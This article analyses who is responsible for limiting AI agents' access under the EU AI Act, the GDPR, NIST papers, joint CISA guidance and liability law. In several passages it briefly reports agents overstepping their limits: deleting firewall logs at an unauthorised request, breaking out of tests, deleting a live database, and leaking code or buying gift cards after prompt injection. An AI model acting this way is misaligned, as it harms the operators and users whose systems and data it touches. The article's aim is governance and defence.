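Under Article 13, the vendor must supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. The vendor can build an oversight measure into the product or identify one for the employer to put in place.

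Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which normally don't include coding agents or email assistants. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

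### Does the Act say who sets an agent's permissions?

The EU AI Act has no general rule of least privilege, and no article makes either the provider or the deployer responsible for choosing which files, accounts or tools an agent can use.

The provider can still affect who is responsible through the instructions for use. If the recruitment vendor writes that employers should connect the agent only to the applicant database, an employer that also connects it to payroll data breaches Article 26. If the instructions don't mention access, the Act provides no default rule. A regulator might instead argue that needless access to payroll data is a risk that Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce through design as far as technically feasible. That argument would put the duty on the vendor, although only the employer knows where its payroll data is.

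The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to assigning responsibility for limiting access. Article 25 requires the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, to ensure that by default only the data necessary for each specific purpose are processed. This requirement expressly covers how accessible the data are. An employer that uses an agent on its applicants' data is normally the controller, so it must limit the agent's access to that data whether or not the AI Act treats the agent as high-risk. But the rule covers only personal data, so it doesn't require the employer to prevent an agent from deleting source code, for example.

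### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk.

A general-purpose agent can easily be used for a new purpose. If an employer buys an office assistant for scheduling meetings and then has it rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must produce the documentation and risk assessment that a recruitment vendor would have produced. The assistant's developer has to cooperate, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, in which case the employer may have to do much more of the work.

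New permissions could have the same effect. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving the recruitment agent a tool for sending rejection letters might meet this definition if the vendor had assessed the agent only as an adviser to human recruiters. Connecting the agent to a second database of applications probably would not.

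Article 25 also covers tools. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with each component supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs. But suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this would cover many MCP servers in public repositories. If the recruitment vendor used one of these servers, it would have to work out for itself what the server can access.

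### How US agencies approached the question

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its main federal documents on agents' access are advisory. Some of them use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones use AI. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order directed agencies to make this change in official communications and non-statutory documents. An "SI agent" in these documents is an AI agent, and the term doesn't imply that it is more intelligent than a person.

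In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security standards, began by asking how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asked whether a policy could change when an agent gains new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources.

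The paper was a draft for public comment on a possible demonstration project, so it binds nobody. It addressed organisations that use agents internally and the companies that supply them, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST received around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said that standards are normally more mature by the time NIST starts this kind of work.

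### What the joint guidance asks of developers and operators

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the most detailed official advice on 1 May. It wrote the advice with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts its recommendations by stage and names the main audience for each. The design stage is for developers, the development stage for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation stages for vendors and operators. The main recommendations on access are:

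| Stage | Recommendations on access |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; limit its permissions to the minimum for approved tasks |
| Development | Allow only approved tools and versions; stop agents from changing their own privileges |
| Deployment | Widen access in phases; deny agents write access to logs |
| Operation | Limit privileges to the minimum for the agent's task; issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions; check every request against a central policy |

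Least privilege therefore appears under both design and operation. The agencies want developers and operators each to apply it, which is sensible because a mistake by one may not matter if the other has set a tighter limit. But they don't explain how to divide the work. A developer could reasonably decide which operations a mail tool offers and let the operator choose the mailbox, or could ship the tool with access to every mailbox and expect the operator to narrow it. The agencies give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of an overly broad permission, but they don't say which party should have prevented it.

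The agencies' longer examples point more towards the operator. Three of their scenarios involve excessive access, and in each one the organisation that deploys the agent grants that access. In one, an organisation lets a patching agent write anywhere in its file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. The developer could have built the agent to check what the person asking was entitled to do, but the agencies mention only the access the organisation granted.

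The guidance is clearer about human approval. "System designers or operators", not the agent, should decide which actions need it, though the guidance again doesn't specify which of the two. The agencies also tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies.

The guidance's broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many current uses fall outside that limit, including any coding agent that can change a live system. But the guidance is general and carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

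### From old habits to ten tenets

In August, NIST published a blog post, *Back to the Future*, about people giving agents their own passwords, long-lived keys and full user accounts. NIST considered these mistakes familiar from decades of managing human users' access. The post is addressed mainly to businesses and tells them to scope an agent's authorisations to fit "business value and risk tolerance". The business therefore decides what an agent may access, based on its own appetite for risk.

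NIST was wary of passing the decision to users, because constant approval requests lead them to click "allow" without thinking. The problem is harder with consumers. If a shopper gives an agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart, and the shop has little or no control over how the agent is set up. NIST says the secure way to connect an agent will also have to be the easy way. Shoppers can't build that connection themselves, so developers and service owners would have to build it.

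A second post, on 27 October, set out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should not depend on its own decisions about what to attempt, and riskier actions should involve a person. The identity system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

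The tenets cover both consumer and business uses, and organisations are to apply them according to the risk. They are not binding, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology cannot yet fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. Those examples might answer the question about least privilege better than another principle could, because whoever builds a working system has to decide who fills in each setting.

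### The October practices on incidents

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating agents. Over the summer, several companies had disclosed that agents had broken out of their tests. The joint guidance had come out five months before this document, which the National Law Review nonetheless calls the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents.

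According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its intended tasks require, and let it contact only the network addresses on a strict allowlist. They should also test these controls before relying on them, and start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

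"Operator" has an unusual meaning in these practices, because they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents before release. An AI company that tests its own model is both developer and operator, so it avoids the usual problem of dividing the work between the two. Dividing the work becomes a problem again when an outside partner helps run the tests, as in Anthropic's case, where each company could have assumed that the other had disconnected the machines.

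The practices cover "SI control incidents", the agencies' term for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. An agent that published private code because of a prompt injection, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, would therefore not have caused a control incident, even if its excess permissions made the leak possible.

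An executive at Mitiga criticises this definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the document's list of layers for operators to monitor omits the tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, but his second objection is fair for anyone who tries to apply the practices to everyday agents. The agencies designed the practices for laboratories, but write that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

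Following the practices is voluntary, and the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance. The lawyers' article in the National Law Review nevertheless predicts that the document will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed or deployed an AI system reasonably, though it cites no case in which this has happened. If a court took that view, a company that had given an agent unlimited network access might have to explain why it ignored published advice.

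### Who bears the loss?

Contracts can allocate losses between a developer and an operator in advance, but they often seem to leave gaps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May drew more than 400 participants, who identified a need for stronger contract provisions on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. They also stressed clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to review their contracts with model developers, including the clauses on indemnity, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses.

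Setup instructions can also affect who bears the risk. GitHub's instructions for its MCP server advise users to enable whatever permissions they feel comfortable granting. That advice isn't necessarily a binding term, but it would help GitHub argue that whoever installed the server chose the access.

People harmed by an AI system usually have no contract with its developer, so they seek compensation from the business they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned wrong information, not access to resources, and the tribunal didn't consider how the airline and the chatbot's developer should share the loss. Still, a company whose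 agent emailed customers' records to a stranger would be unwise to argue that the agent was responsible.

EU law will make developers liable for some losses. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable to individuals for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, including the destruction of data that those individuals don't use professionally, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. If an agent shipped with needlessly broad access and deleted somebody's family photographs, that person could argue that the access was a defect. A business that lost its live database, as Jason Lemkin temporarily did, could not use this law.

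Credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference panel, according to Biometric Update. Payment rules distinguish authorised from unauthorised payments, which is difficult when a customer has given an agent general permission to shop. US debit card rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear how this rule, which lawmakers wrote with people in mind, would apply to an agent that had permission to buy groceries and bought gift cards after reading an injected instruction. A narrow, recorded permission would at least give the customer evidence of what they had authorised.

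### Least privilege without a single author

The official documents agree on a good deal. The joint guidance and both NIST posts want agents to have their own identities and short-lived access, and none of them trusts the model's training to enforce its limits. They differ over how to measure the minimum, and over who has to work it out:

| Document | What access should be limited to | Who should limit it |
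| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | No general limit | Not specified |
| NIST's concept paper | Least privilege, with the method left open | Left open |
| Joint guidance, design | The minimum for approved tasks | Mainly developers |
| Joint guidance, operation | The minimum for the agent's task | Vendors and operators |
| Joint guidance, appendix | The minimum for each role | Not specified |
| NIST's August post | What fits business value and risk tolerance | Mainly businesses |
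| October practices | What the intended tasks require | Operators, mainly those testing advanced agents |
| NIST's tenets | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Organisations, according to risk |

An AI system's role can justify much more access than a single task requires. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a coding assistant's role might justify all 40 of its GitHub tools, while summarising one repository's issues requires two. A company that gave the assistant all 40 for that task could claim to have followed the joint guidance's appendix, but it would not have followed the recommendation for operators.

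An operator can't work out the minimum permissions for a task without knowing which ones the agent's tools require. The joint guidance says developers should keep permissions to a minimum, but it doesn't say they should publish a list of the permissions each tool needs.
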